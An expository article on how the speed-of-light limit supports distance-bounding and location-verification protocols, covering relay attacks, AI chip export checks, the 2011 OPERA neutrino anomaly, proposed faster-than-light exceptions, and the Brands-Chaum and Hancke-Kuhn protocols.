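# The speed of light as a basis for guarantees about location and isolation

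## The speed limit on signals and the argument built on it

Information cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum. A device that answers an unpredictable question very quickly must therefore be close to whoever asked it, and two people far enough apart cannot confer before each has to reply. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have built methods on these facts. Some methods set an upper bound on the distance to a device, some test whether a device is where it claims to be, and others keep two parties from exchanging messages for a short time. How much a method proves depends on its other assumptions, such as secret keys, accurate clocks or hardware that nobody has opened.

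Location guarantees are useful where proof of identity does not show where something is. A car that unlocks for a wireless key, or a shop terminal that takes contactless cards, uses cryptography to check that the right key or card is answering. A thief can get past this check without breaking the cryptography. One accomplice stands by the car and another by the owner's front door, and their radio equipment relays the messages between the car and the real key inside the house. Only the extra travel time reveals the relay. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips face a related problem, since a buyer can declare one country and ship the chips on to another. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that companies can forge the shipping documents. It also describes a 2026 US indictment over an alleged smuggling scheme that showed inspectors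 non-working replicas of servers, including serial-number stickers. A timed reply from the chip itself would be harder to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators could use such location data to decide where to investigate.

### Distance as time

The speed of light in a vacuum, written c, is exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, because the metre is defined in terms of c. For most purposes, 300,000 kilometres per second is close enough. Light is slower inside materials, and travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass optical fibre. A signal that has to go out and come back reaches only half as far in the same time.

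| Time | One way, vacuum | One way, glass fibre | Out and back, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 30 cm | 20 cm | 15 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 300 m | 200 m | 150 m |
| 1 millisecond | 300 km | 200 km | 150 km |

The limit also determines which events can influence each other. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to get from the Earth to the Moon. Suppose someone on Earth flips a coin, and one second later an astronaut on the Moon flips another. News of the first flip can't have reached the Moon by then, so the first flip can't affect the second. Physicists call two events spacelike separated when they are too far apart in space, and too close in time, for light to pass between them. If the second flip happens two seconds after the first, a radio message can reach the astronaut beforehand, so the flips are not spacelike separated.

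Relativity extends the limit from light to signals of every kind. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which of two spacelike separated events came first, so a signal faster than light would arrive before it left for some of them. Nobody has ever recorded such a signal.

### The distance bound

The basic test has two parties, a verifier and a prover. The prover is the device or person under test, and it may cheat. The verifier sends a challenge, times the prover's answer and draws the conclusion. The challenge is an unpredictable message, usually a string of random bits.

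The prover shows that the answer comes from the right device by using a secret key, a long random number that outsiders do not know. In some systems the verifier also has a copy of the key. The prover combines the key with the challenge by a fixed recipe, and the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results. In other systems only the prover has the key, and it computes a number called a signature from the key and the message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public number, but as far as anyone knows, only the holder of the key can make one in a reasonable time.

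Let the verifier send the challenge at time zero, and let the answering party be at distance d. The challenge reaches that party no earlier than d/c. An answer that depends on the challenge cannot leave before then, and its own journey takes at least another d/c. The round-trip time T is thus at least 2d/c, which gives

d ≤ cT/2.

Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US Congress, gives an example in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted device at a known location sends a message to an AI chip, which signs it and sends it back. If the signed message returns within 10 microseconds, the chip was at most 1.5 kilometres away when it replied. It could have been in any direction from the trusted device, and it may have moved since.

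Bogner, Abidin and colleagues (2026), in *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding*, prove the same thing from the cheater's side. Their verifier allows a maximum distance B and rejects any answer that arrives more than 2B/c after it sends the challenge. To meet this deadline, a party at a greater distance δ must send its message no later than 2B/c − δ/c after the challenge is sent. Because B is smaller than δ, this is before δ/c, the earliest time the challenge can reach that party. The message is therefore statistically independent of the challenge. The proof holds regardless of the party's equipment or computing power.

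The distant party can still guess. If each challenge is one random bit and the correct answer has to match it, a guess is right half the time. A verifier that repeats the round n times and requires every answer to be correct will accept a guesser with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For the protocol that Bogner and colleagues analyse, 80 rounds without noise reduce this probability to 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

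### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Limit: no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum.
2. Freshness: nobody could have prepared the answer before the verifier sent the challenge.
3. Identity: only the named device could have given the answer.
4. Clocks and positions: the verifier measured T correctly and knows where its own equipment stands.

Conclusion: when it answered, the named device was within cT/2 of the verifier.

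Papers do not always state all four. *GDB* (2010), a paper on distance bounding within groups of devices, lists two assumptions: that challenges are unpredictable and that they travel at the maximum possible speed. *Time, Computational Complexity, and Probability in the Analysis of Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2017) criticises the usual notation for such protocols for leaving many assumptions about time unspecified. The argument depends on each of the four, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

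A verifier loses the guarantee if it calculates distance using any speed slower than that of light in a vacuum. Some systems measure distance with ultrasound, because sound is about a million times slower than light and cheap hardware can time it. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) describes how to beat them. The attacker puts one box beside the verifier and another beside the prover, and links the two by radio, which is much faster than sound. The sound then crosses only a short gap at each end. When the verifier multiplies the short delay by the speed of sound, the prover appears to be almost next to it.

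Clulow and colleagues advise using a medium in which signals travel as close as possible to c, which excludes sound and also counts against wires and optical fibre. For a round trip of one millisecond, a verifier using the speed of light in glass computes a maximum distance of 100 kilometres, but a prover with a straight radio path could be 150 kilometres away. No technology can beat the 150-kilometre limit, so it is a hard bound. The 100-kilometre limit is a calibrated bound, which holds only as long as the prover has no faster link.

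Freshness fails most simply when the verifier repeats its challenges. A prover a thousand kilometres away that knows the next challenge can send its answer early, so that it arrives just after the challenge goes out. A random challenge does not help if the timed answer does not depend on it. Clulow and colleagues discuss a design in which the prover returns random bits of its own during the timed exchange, and a dishonest prover can send them early. Challenge bits from a random physical process do not exist until the verifier makes them, so a prover cannot learn them beforehand. A program that stretches a short seed into a long random-looking sequence is a weaker source, since anyone who works out the seed knows every challenge to come.

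Without the identity premise, a quick answer proves only that something nearby received the challenge, which an echo would also prove. The key is meant to tie the answer to one device, but a key is information, so its holder can copy it. Bogner and colleagues note that a distant prover can trivially defeat the test by giving its long-term key to a helper beside the verifier, and Clulow and colleagues set the case aside for the same reason.

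Smaller leaks can be enough. Fujii's *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* recounts an attack in which an accomplice next to a radio station has stolen the random numbers that a distant device was about to use. The accomplice carries out the timed exchange in the device's place, then sends the same challenges to the device, which signs them as usual. The verifier receives a genuine signature but measures a false round-trip time. The speed of light does not prevent this attack. Either the key holder must have a reason to guard the key, as the owner of a bank card does, or the key must be stored in hardware from which even the owner cannot extract it.

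The verifier is responsible for ensuring that the clocks and positions are correct. A timer that reads a round trip one microsecond short makes the prover appear 150 metres closer than it is. Round-trip timing needs only one clock, which the verifier owns, whereas one-way timing compares the sender's clock with the receiver's. Fujii's scheme is one-way: a mobile device times broadcasts from trusted stations against a precise internal clock, and the scheme is secure only while nobody, including the device's user, can tamper with that clock. Satellite navigation is also one-way, and Singh, Leu and colleagues (2019) observe in *UWB-ED* that attackers can spoof GPS to make distances look shorter or longer. Positions depend on trusted equipment too. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who takes over a landmark, a server at a known place that times replies from a chip, can falsify the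 measurements.

*GDB* subtracts the prover's processing time from T before halving, but cautions that this time must be negligible, because otherwise a prover with a fast computer could claim a false distance. If a verifier allows one microsecond for processing, a prover that answers at once can appear up to 150 metres closer than it is. The bound cT/2 subtracts nothing, so it is looser for honest devices but requires no assumption about dishonest ones.

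### The asymmetry of delay

Timing can prove that a prover is near, but not that it is far away. The measured time T is the sum of the light's travel time, 2d/c, and all other delays, such as processing, detours in the cable, queues in the network, and deliberate waiting. These delays can't be less than zero, but the prover can make them as long as it likes, and the verifier sees only the total. A prover ten metres away can therefore appear to be 150 kilometres away by waiting a millisecond, but a prover 150 kilometres away has no way to appear ten metres away.

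An outsider can also add delay between two honest devices. Singh and colleagues describe an attacker who cancels or distorts the real radio signal and replays a copy slightly later, without guessing the signal or breaking any cryptography. Their countermeasure hides a secret random pattern in very short radio pulses, so that attempts to cancel the signal leave traces. With suitable settings, the attacker succeeds less than 0.016% of the time. But this protection assumes that both devices are honest and that no attacker's hardware can read a pulse of about two nanoseconds and cancel it in time. Neither assumption follows from the speed of light, and an attacker with better hardware could make the second one false.

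A verifier can therefore learn almost nothing from a slow answer, because the prover may be far away, nearby with a bad connection, or nearby and delaying its reply on purpose. A fast answer shows that the prover is close to the verifier, and so not somewhere far away. Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials who time a chip's reply "can rule out that the chip is further away". A chip can prove that it is not in one country only by proving that it is somewhere else, and this works only if there is a single copy of the chip's key. Similarly, a verifier who wants to show that two parties are far apart needs two stations, one close to each of them.

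### Security against cleverness

Cleverness cannot defeat a guarantee whose premises put no limit on the adversary's knowledge, ingenuity or computing power. Part of the argument for the distance bound meets this standard. If the challenges are physically random and the verifier's instruments are sound, something within cT/2 must have received the challenge and answered it. But to conclude that the named device was there, the verifier must also assume that the adversary does not know the key and, usually, that the adversary cannot compute a forgery without it.

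Bogner and colleagues' limit of one half per round on a distant prover's chance of success holds for any amount of computing power. But their defence against outsiders who relay messages relies on a keyed function whose output no quantum computer with a realistic running time can distinguish from random.

That second reliance is an example of computational security, in which cheating is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, as *Cryptography in the Bounded-Quantum-Storage Model* (2007) explains. Such security usually depends on a problem that people believe is hard, such as factoring a very large number, and a new idea can make a hard problem easier. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased AI models recently found, without any new machine, a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption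 standards. The company says that the attack poses no real-world risk today.

Information-theoretic security holds however much computing power the adversary has. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) describes it as independent of the attack, since it assumes nothing about the adversary's capabilities. It can still depend on a secret, and even a perfectly secure cipher gives no protection against someone who has copied the key.

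Relying on a computational assumption is less risky in a timed test than in ordinary encryption, because a forged answer is worthless after the deadline, while an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and wait decades for a better algorithm. *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) describes a protocol as having everlasting security if an adversary can defeat it only by breaking the assumption while the protocol is running. A distance bound nearly has this property, but an adversary may have had years before the test to work on a long-lived key.

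Resource-bounded security assumes a limit on the adversary's equipment. *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2008) gives the example of an adversary with unlimited computing power but limited storage, and still calls such schemes information-theoretic. An adversary could defeat them with a larger memory, which takes money and engineering more than insight.

Statistical evidence is weaker still. If thousands of measurements show that replies from a certain city take about 20 milliseconds, a new reply that takes 20 milliseconds suggests that city, but that inference can fail if somebody deliberately adds a delay or lays a faster cable. A guessing prover's 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of success is also a probability, but it comes from the verifier's own random bits, and a distant prover has no strategy that raises it.

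## Whether the limit has exceptions

The distance bound fails if a cheater can send a signal faster than light. A distant prover could then receive the challenge early and return the correct answer on time, and the verifier couldn't detect this even with a secret key and a perfect clock. Physicists have recorded several things that move faster than c, but nobody has used any of them to send a message.

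### Signals, peaks and fronts

If someone on Earth sweeps a laser across the face of the Moon, the bright spot can cross the surface faster than c. Nothing travels across the Moon with it, because the light reaching each patch comes separately from Earth at speed c. An astronaut standing under the spot therefore cannot use it to send a message to a colleague further along. *Limits on the free-space group velocity of optical wave packets* (2026) calls this the lighthouse effect. Points of zero brightness in a wave pattern can also move faster than light. *Superluminal Correlations in Ensembles of Optical Phase Singularities* (2025) describes such points inside a thin crystal, where their average speed was about c and some moved faster.

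A signal is a change that one party makes and another can detect. Gauthier and Boyd, in *Fast Light, Slow Light and Optical Precursors*, interpret special relativity as a limit on how fast information can travel between two parties. On this interpretation, other kinds of motion can exceed c.

Light inside a material has more than one speed. The crests of a pure wave of frequency ω move at the phase velocity,

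v_p = c/n(ω),

where n is the material's refractive index. If n is below 1, the crests move faster than c, but an endless train of identical crests contains no news. To send a message, the sender has to change the wave, for example by making a pulse. A pulse is a sum of waves of many frequencies, and its peak is the place where they are in step. The peak moves at the group velocity,

v_g = c/(n + ω dn/dω).

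Near a frequency that a gas strongly absorbs, n falls steeply as ω rises, so the second term is large and negative. The group velocity can then exceed c or even become negative. When it is negative, the peak of a pulse leaves the gas before the incoming peak has entered it. Physicists call both cases fast light. *Against Dogma* (2014) dates the first experimental evidence of fast light to 1970.

The speed that matters for messages is the front velocity, the speed of the boundary between the region where the wave is still exactly zero and the region where it is not. Gauthier and Boyd recount how Arnold Sommerfeld and his student Léon Brillouin took up the problem in 1907. Sommerfeld calculated that the front moves at c in every material. A material changes the speed of light because the wave sets the material's electrons moving, and they add waves of their own. But electrons take time to respond,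 so the front passes through as if the material were a vacuum.

A fast-light material forms an early peak from the part of the pulse that has already arrived. The peak can move closer to the pulse's front but never past it. *Superluminal Signals* concludes that a receiver therefore cannot detect anything before the front arrives.

Swaim and Glasser (2017), in *Causality and information transfer in simultaneously slow- and fast-light media*, tested this with an 80-millimetre cell of warm potassium vapour. Light crosses that distance in a vacuum in about 0.3 nanoseconds. The cell produced a copy of each incoming pulse, and the copy's peak emerged 60 nanoseconds ahead of a reference pulse that went around the cell. Swaim and Glasser then cut a sharp step into the incoming pulse to represent new information. The copy's peak still came early, but the step did not arrive ahead of the reference.

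Information can also travel faster than the peak. In *Fast causal information transmission in a medium with a slow group velocity*, Stenner, Gauthier and Neifeld used a material that slowed the peaks to 0.006c, but measured an information speed of about 1.03c, with an uncertainty wide enough to include c. It therefore matters when a verifier starts and stops its timer. The hard bound holds if T runs from when the first trace of the challenge leaves until the verifier has received everything it uses to read the answer. Timing from peak to peak can give a shorter T.

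Physicists still disagree about where in a pulse the information lies. Duke University's *The Fast-Light Debate* describes two camps. Raymond Chiao and coworkers place the information at sudden breaks in the waveform, which move at exactly c. Günter Nimtz and Astrid Haibel object that no real source can make a perfectly sudden break. They argue that a whole pulse can arrive early, but by less than its own length, so cause still precedes effect. Neither account gives a distant prover a way to react to a challenge before the challenge's front arrives.

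Single photons were another possible exception, since quantum theory predicts only probabilities for when each one arrives. *Narrowband Biphotons* (2015) reviews an experiment that gave single photons a waveform with a sharp leading step and found no observable chance of a photon travelling faster than c. *Tunneling times of single photons* (2021) covers barriers that seem to let pulses through faster than light, but even there the earliest signal that the source has been switched on travels at c.

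A more recent paper argues that information itself can exceed the limit. *Supersonic and Superluminal Energy and Speed of Information via Temporal Interference* (2025) considers a wave that reaches a receiver by two routes, one direct and one reflected, and simulates the effect for sound. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Have Found a Way*, describes how interference between the two can make the combined peak of energy appear early. If s(t) is what the sender emits, and the routes take times t₁ and t₂ with t₁ the shorter, the receiver gets

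r(t) = a₁s(t − t₁) + a₂s(t − t₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two arrivals. Nothing that the sender does at time zero can affect r before t₁, which is at least the direct distance divided by c. Interference can therefore shift a peak, and any measure of information speed that depends on the pulse's shape, but a sender's new decision still takes the full time to arrive.

### Entangled particles

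Two particles are entangled when their joint quantum state cannot be split into a separate state for each. Measurements on them can give matching results at any distance, and Bell experiments have found a closer match than any properties the particles shared in advance could produce. The results look as if one particle sends a signal to the other.

The no-communication theorem shows that nobody can use this to send a message. Let Alice hold one particle and Bob the other, and let ρ be their joint state. Everything that Bob can observe on his own follows from his reduced state, ρ_B = Tr_A[ρ], where Tr_A means summing over all the possibilities on Alice's side. Any operation of Alice's, including a measurement, corresponds to a set of operators Kᵢ, one for each possible result. They satisfy Σᵢ Kᵢ†Kᵢ = I, which says that the probabilities of her results add up to one. After her operation, Bob's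 reduced state is

ρ′_B = Σᵢ Tr_A[(Kᵢ ⊗ I) ρ (Kᵢ† ⊗ I)]
= Tr_A[(Σᵢ Kᵢ†Kᵢ ⊗ I) ρ]
= Tr_A[ρ] = ρ_B.

The second line moves Kᵢ† to the front, which the rules of the trace allow because Kᵢ† acts only on Alice's side. Bob's state is the same as before, so no measurement he makes can reveal what Alice did or whether she did anything.

For example, take a pair that always gives equal results, both 0 or both 1, when Alice and Bob make the same measurement. If Alice measures her particle, Bob's becomes a definite 0 or 1 with equal probability. If she makes a different kind of measurement, his particle enters one of two other states, again with equal probability. Averaged over her results, Bob's statistics are identical in both cases, and he sees random bits.

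Bob's state does change for someone who knows Alice's result. *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) points out that the same is true of ordinary probability. Someone who finds a left glove in a drawer learns at once that the missing glove is a right one, wherever it is, but this sends no signal. Alice could send a signal if she could choose her result, but in quantum theory the result is random. Alice and Bob can see that their results match only by comparing them, and *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) stresses that this requires ordinary communication, which cannot travel faster than light.

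The proof of the no-communication theorem assumes that Alice's operation acts only on her own particle, which is written as the identity operator I on Bob's side. The theorem therefore shows that entanglement adds no channel between Alice and Bob, but relativity has to rule out the other channels.

### An apparent exception in 2011

In September 2011 a large experiment appeared to contradict relativity. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending neutrinos through 730 kilometres of rock to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Neutrinos pass through matter almost unhindered. The first version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have in a vacuum. The reported lead, equivalent to about 18 metres, was about six times the combined uncertainty.

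There was already evidence against such a speed. In 1987 detectors on Earth had caught neutrinos from an exploding star, and their arrival showed that they travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. The OPERA result implied a difference of about 25 parts in a million. The 1987 neutrinos had much less energy, however, so the two measurements did not strictly conflict.

The OPERA team had checked its work for months without finding a fault. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that the team published the anomaly and asked other physicists to examine it. Some suspected that the 10.5-microsecond neutrino pulses were long enough to have distorted the statistical analysis. CERN therefore sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, and OPERA detected 20 usable neutrinos, which were also early. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause,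 but the repeat used the same clock, so it could not rule out a clock error.

The error came from the underground clock, which received timing pulses from a satellite receiver on the surface through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. When the team measured the delay along this path again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. In the corrected version of the paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues trace the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light reached the receiving circuit, so it reacted late. The underground clock therefore ran behind and recorded too early a time for each neutrino. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had partly hidden the first.

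Muons, particles from cosmic rays, provided an independent check because some crossed both OPERA and LVD, a detector 160 metres away with its own clock. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped by 73 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 9, in about August 2008. It returned to its old value in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. After the corrections, the neutrinos' lead shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, less than the measurement's uncertainty. By June 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had found speeds consistent with that of light.

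The fourth premise, which concerns the verifier's own clocks, had failed, although it looked like a failure of the first. A second clock revealed the fault, which more data from the same clock could not have done. A verifier that measures an impossibly fast answer should also suspect its own equipment. A smaller fault is more dangerous when it gives a believable but false distance.

Physicists are still searching for real violations of the limit, with better instruments. The limit depends on Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers. Dumé (2026), in *Underwater neutrino detector sets new limits on Einstein's special relativity*, reports that the KM3NeT collaboration has found no violation of this principle.

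### Proposed exceptions

Theorists have suggested several ways around the limit. The simplest is the tachyon, a hypothetical particle that always moves faster than light. Nobody has detected one. In quantum field theory, a field with a tachyon's imaginary mass is unstable, and the front of a disturbance in it still moves at c, so the field could not be used to send a signal faster than light.

General relativity allows space to bend, and some solutions of its equations contain shortcuts. A wormhole would join two distant places by a short tunnel. In a warp geometry, which Miguel Alcubierre proposed in 1994, space contracts in front of a traveller and expands behind. Nothing overtakes a light ray travelling beside it in either case, but a signal could still arrive before light that took the ordinary route. That would be enough for a prover to cheat.

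A wormhole that stays open long enough to serve as a shortcut needs negative energy, and so does Alcubierre's warp bubble. Quantum theory permits small amounts for short times, but nobody knows how to collect enough to build either one. Early estimates of the amount needed for a warp bubble exceeded all the mass in the observable universe. Later designs need less, but any that would travel faster than light still need some. A traveller also can't create the bubble from inside, because no signal can get from the traveller to its leading edge. Someone travelling slower than light would have to prepare the route beforehand.

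The Scharnhorst effect, which Klaus Scharnhorst predicted in 1990, needs no exotic matter. Empty space contains quantum fluctuations that slightly affect light, and two parallel metal plates suppress some of them. According to the calculation, light crossing the gap should move very slightly faster than c. With plates a micrometre apart, the gain is less than one part in 10³⁰. Light crosses such a gap in about three femtoseconds, so it would save less than 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and a wider gap makes the effect weaker. This is too small for any instrument to measure or for anyone to use to cheat. The calculation gives the phase velocity of low-frequency light, so it does not settle whether the front velocity exceeds c.

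The last candidate comes from pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics also known as Bohmian mechanics. In this theory every particle has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. When particles are entangled, the motion of one depends instantly on the positions of the others, however far away they are. This effect cannot be used to send signals as long as the positions follow the random distribution that ordinary quantum theory predicts, a condition called quantum equilibrium. Antony Valentini showed in 1991 that matter outside this equilibrium would allow instantaneous signals.

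Of all the candidates, this one would give the most useful transmitter, because it would not need astronomical energy. But a cheater would need a supply of matter out of quantum equilibrium, and every system that physicists have tested obeys the ordinary quantum statistics. Simulations suggest that such matter usually settles into equilibrium quickly, so any remnant would probably have to date from the early universe. *Experiment that may or may not disprove Bohmian mechanics* (Wogan, 2026) also describes a continuing argument over whether one experiment has refuted the theory itself.

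### A law without conditions

A law of physics might also have conditions that nobody has stated. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that laws are typically true only ceteris paribus ("other things being equal"). Newton's law of gravity predicts a planet's path well, but not the path of a banknote blowing across a square, because the wind affects the banknote more than gravity does. In her view, laws hold in arrangements that shield out other causes, such as the solar system or a carefully built apparatus, and we have little reason to think they hold everywhere. If the light limit held only under such conditions, an adversary could look for a situation outside them.

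John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith hold that fundamental laws need no such clause. The law of gravity correctly gives one of the forces on the banknote, whatever the wind. It would be a mistake to predict the banknote's path from that force alone. The clause is needed for the prediction, which assumes that the list of forces is complete.

The light limit fits this second account well. It rules out any influence spreading faster than c, including the influence of equipment an adversary adds. Because it does not predict what any object will do, an extra cause cannot make it false. In relativistic quantum theory, the exact form of the rule is that AB − BA = 0 whenever A and B represent measurements at spacelike separated places, which means that neither measurement can affect the statistics of the other. The words "in a vacuum" only specify how to find the value of c, so they are not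 a shielding clause. Signals in glass, rock or potassium vapour have the same maximum speed.

Where gravity curves space, the limit is that no signal can outrun light along the same path, and distances and travel times depend on the curvature. This hardly matters near the Earth. Adam and colleagues estimated the effect of the Earth's gravity on their 730-kilometre path at one part in 10⁸, or about seven millimetres.

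Cartwright's argument is a stronger objection to the evidence for the limit than to the limit itself. Experiments have tested the limit in particular places, and we infer that it holds everywhere else. But the tests include beams through rock, light from distant stars and pulses in materials chosen to make light behave strangely. A verifier on Earth only needs the limit to hold through air, cables and rock, over at most a few thousand kilometres.

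Other maximum speeds do depend on conditions. The speed of light in glass fibre is one of them, which is why it gives only a calibrated bound. Lieb–Robinson velocities are a subtler case. Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved in 1972 that in a grid of quantum particles that act only on their neighbours, influences spread at no more than some finite speed v. For measurements A and B at distance d, and a delay t between them, the size of A(t)B − BA(t) is at most

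C exp(−(d − vt)/ξ),

where C and ξ are constants. Before the time d/v the influence is extremely small, but it need not be zero. The value of v depends on how strongly the neighbours interact, so it varies from one material to another. Anyone who runs a wire across the grid connects distant particles directly, and the theorem no longer applies. No such change to the apparatus gets around c.

If the limit is exact, greater intelligence does not help an adversary break it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a paper on controlling advanced AI, argues that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and gives faster-than-light travel as an example of something our universe does not allow. Mathematics can prove that relativistic theory permits no faster signal, but only experiments can show that the theory describes the world. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel,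 quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a safety proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This could happen to the light limit, although any new theory would have to agree with the measurements that support the old one. To beat the limit, an adversary would have to discover an effect that a century of experiments has missed and then build a transmitter that uses it.

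## Bounding how far away a device is

A distance bound is useful only if the prover answers quickly. A contactless card takes several milliseconds to do a cryptographic calculation, and in one millisecond a signal could travel 150 kilometres and back, so a door lock that timed the whole calculation could not verify that the card was in the room. Distance-bounding protocols therefore have the prover do its slow cryptographic calculations before or after the timed part. During the timed part, the prover only sends back single bits, which can take a few nanoseconds each.

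### Two protocols

Brands and Chaum presented the first protocol of this kind at a conference in 1993 and described it in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994).

1. The prover picks n random bits, M₁ to Mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge bit Cᵢ and starts its timer. The prover immediately replies with Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ, which means Mᵢ if the challenge is 0 and the opposite of Mᵢ if it is 1. They do this n times.
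3. The prover opens the commitment and signs the full list of challenges and replies.
4. The verifier accepts if the commitment, the replies and the signature are all correct and every reply arrived in time.

The commitment stops a distant prover from cheating on its own. Without it, the prover could send random replies early, wait for the challenges to arrive, and then claim to have chosen whichever M makes the replies correct. Once M is fixed, each correct reply depends on a challenge the prover has not yet received, so an early reply is a guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. If the commitment is a hash (a short fingerprint of the data), this also assumes that the prover cannot find a second string with the same hash.

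The signature stops an outsider from making a distant, honest prover seem close. An outsider beside the verifier could send the prover made-up challenges ahead of time and collect its replies. But the prover would then sign those made-up challenges, and its signature would match the verifier's list only if the outsider had guessed every challenge correctly. The outsider could guess the replies instead, with the same (1/2)ⁿ chance of success.

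Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, designed a simpler protocol for cards and tags with little computing power. The prover and verifier share a secret key K. The verifier first sends a nonce, a number that it will never use again for this purpose. Both sides feed the key and the nonce into a function whose output looks random, and split the result into two registers of n bits each. Then the timed part begins. If the challenge is 0, the prover replies with the next bit of register 0, and if it is 1, with the next bit of register 1. It discards the bit that it did not use. Hancke and Kuhn give this example with eight rounds:

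| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This protocol has no final signature, so an accomplice can question the prover early without leaving evidence. Half the time the accomplice guesses the challenge correctly and gets the right reply in advance. The other half, it gets a bit from the wrong register, and the prover has discarded the right one. The accomplice then has to guess, and is right half the time. Its chance per round is

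1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

and its chance of passing n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. A dishonest prover acting alone does equally well. It knows both registers, and in about half the positions they hold the same bit, so it can send that bit early without knowing the challenge. In the other positions it has to guess.

A cheat who has probability p of passing each round has probability pⁿ of passing all n rounds. To reduce the chance of fooling the verifier to one in 100 million, Brands and Chaum's protocol needs 27 rounds and Hancke and Kuhn's needs about 64.

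Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs extra rounds, but it can tolerate errors, which is useful because short radio pulses often arrive garbled. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, one garbled challenge makes the prover sign a list that differs from the verifier's. In Hancke and Kuhn's, the verifier can accept a few wrong replies, although this also makes cheating easier. With 64 rounds, allowing up to four errors raises a cheat's chance of passing from about one in 100 million to about one in 10,000.

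Hancke and Kuhn also had to stop an accomplice from collecting both registers by running the card twice with the same nonce, using opposite challenges the second time. The accomplice has time for this if it can speed up the card, which is possible with the many cards that take their clock signal from the reader. A filter that rejects a clock running at twice the normal speed prevents the attack. The card can also add its own nonce, so that the registers differ in each run.

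Most later designs follow one of these two protocols. Some use several verifiers to narrow down a position, and others use the timed exchange to check that a device has erased its memory.

### The processing allowance

Even looking up one bit takes time. If the verifier allows a processing time t, the bound becomes

d ≤ c(T − t)/2.

The formula is safe only if no prover can answer in less than t. Suppose a lock should open for cards within 3 metres. Light takes 20 nanoseconds to travel that distance and back. If ordinary cards take 100 nanoseconds to reply, the lock has to accept any answer that arrives within 120 nanoseconds. A cheat with better electronics that replies in 10 nanoseconds has 110 left for travel, so it can be 16.5 metres away. Each nanosecond saved on processing adds 15 centimetres to that distance. The hard bound, which assumes that a cheat needs no processing time, is 18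 metres.

Engineers have therefore tried to build provers that reply faster. *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) compares four earlier designs with processing times of about 100, 40, 3 and 1 nanoseconds. A dishonest prover with instant electronics could appear 15 metres closer than it is if the verifier allows for the slowest design's processing time, and 15 centimetres closer if the verifier allows for the fastest's.

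The one-nanosecond design is fast because the prover does not read the challenge. It reflects the signal straight back and answers by choosing the frequency channel on which the signal returns. Since these choices do not depend on the challenge, a distant prover can work them out beforehand and give them to an accomplice near the verifier. Most standard protocols, including the two above, cannot run on such hardware because their replies depend on the challenge. They must allow the prover time to read it, so a cheating prover that reads it faster can be further away and still reply in time.

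### Four kinds of fraud

Researchers distinguish four ways of appearing closer than one is. Two of them have colourful names that do not refer to real groups.

| Fraud | Who cheats | Method | Premise attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A distant prover, alone | Answer before the challenge arrives, or faster than the allowance assumes | Freshness |
| Mafia fraud | Outsiders; the prover is honest | Relay messages to the distant prover and try to supply its timed answers early | Identity |
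| Terrorist fraud | A distant prover and an accomplice near the verifier | Give the accomplice what it needs to answer | Identity |
| Distance hijacking | A distant prover; an honest device near the verifier is used unknowingly | Let the honest device answer, then claim its answers | Identity |

The car thieves in the first section were committing mafia fraud. A relay alone cannot defeat a properly timed exchange, because the signal still has to travel from the verifier to the prover and back, and no route through the thieves' equipment is shorter than the straight line. The round trip therefore takes at least 2d/c. To make the prover seem closer, the thieves have to supply an answer before the prover's own could arrive, either by guessing it or by exploiting a weakness in the radio signal.

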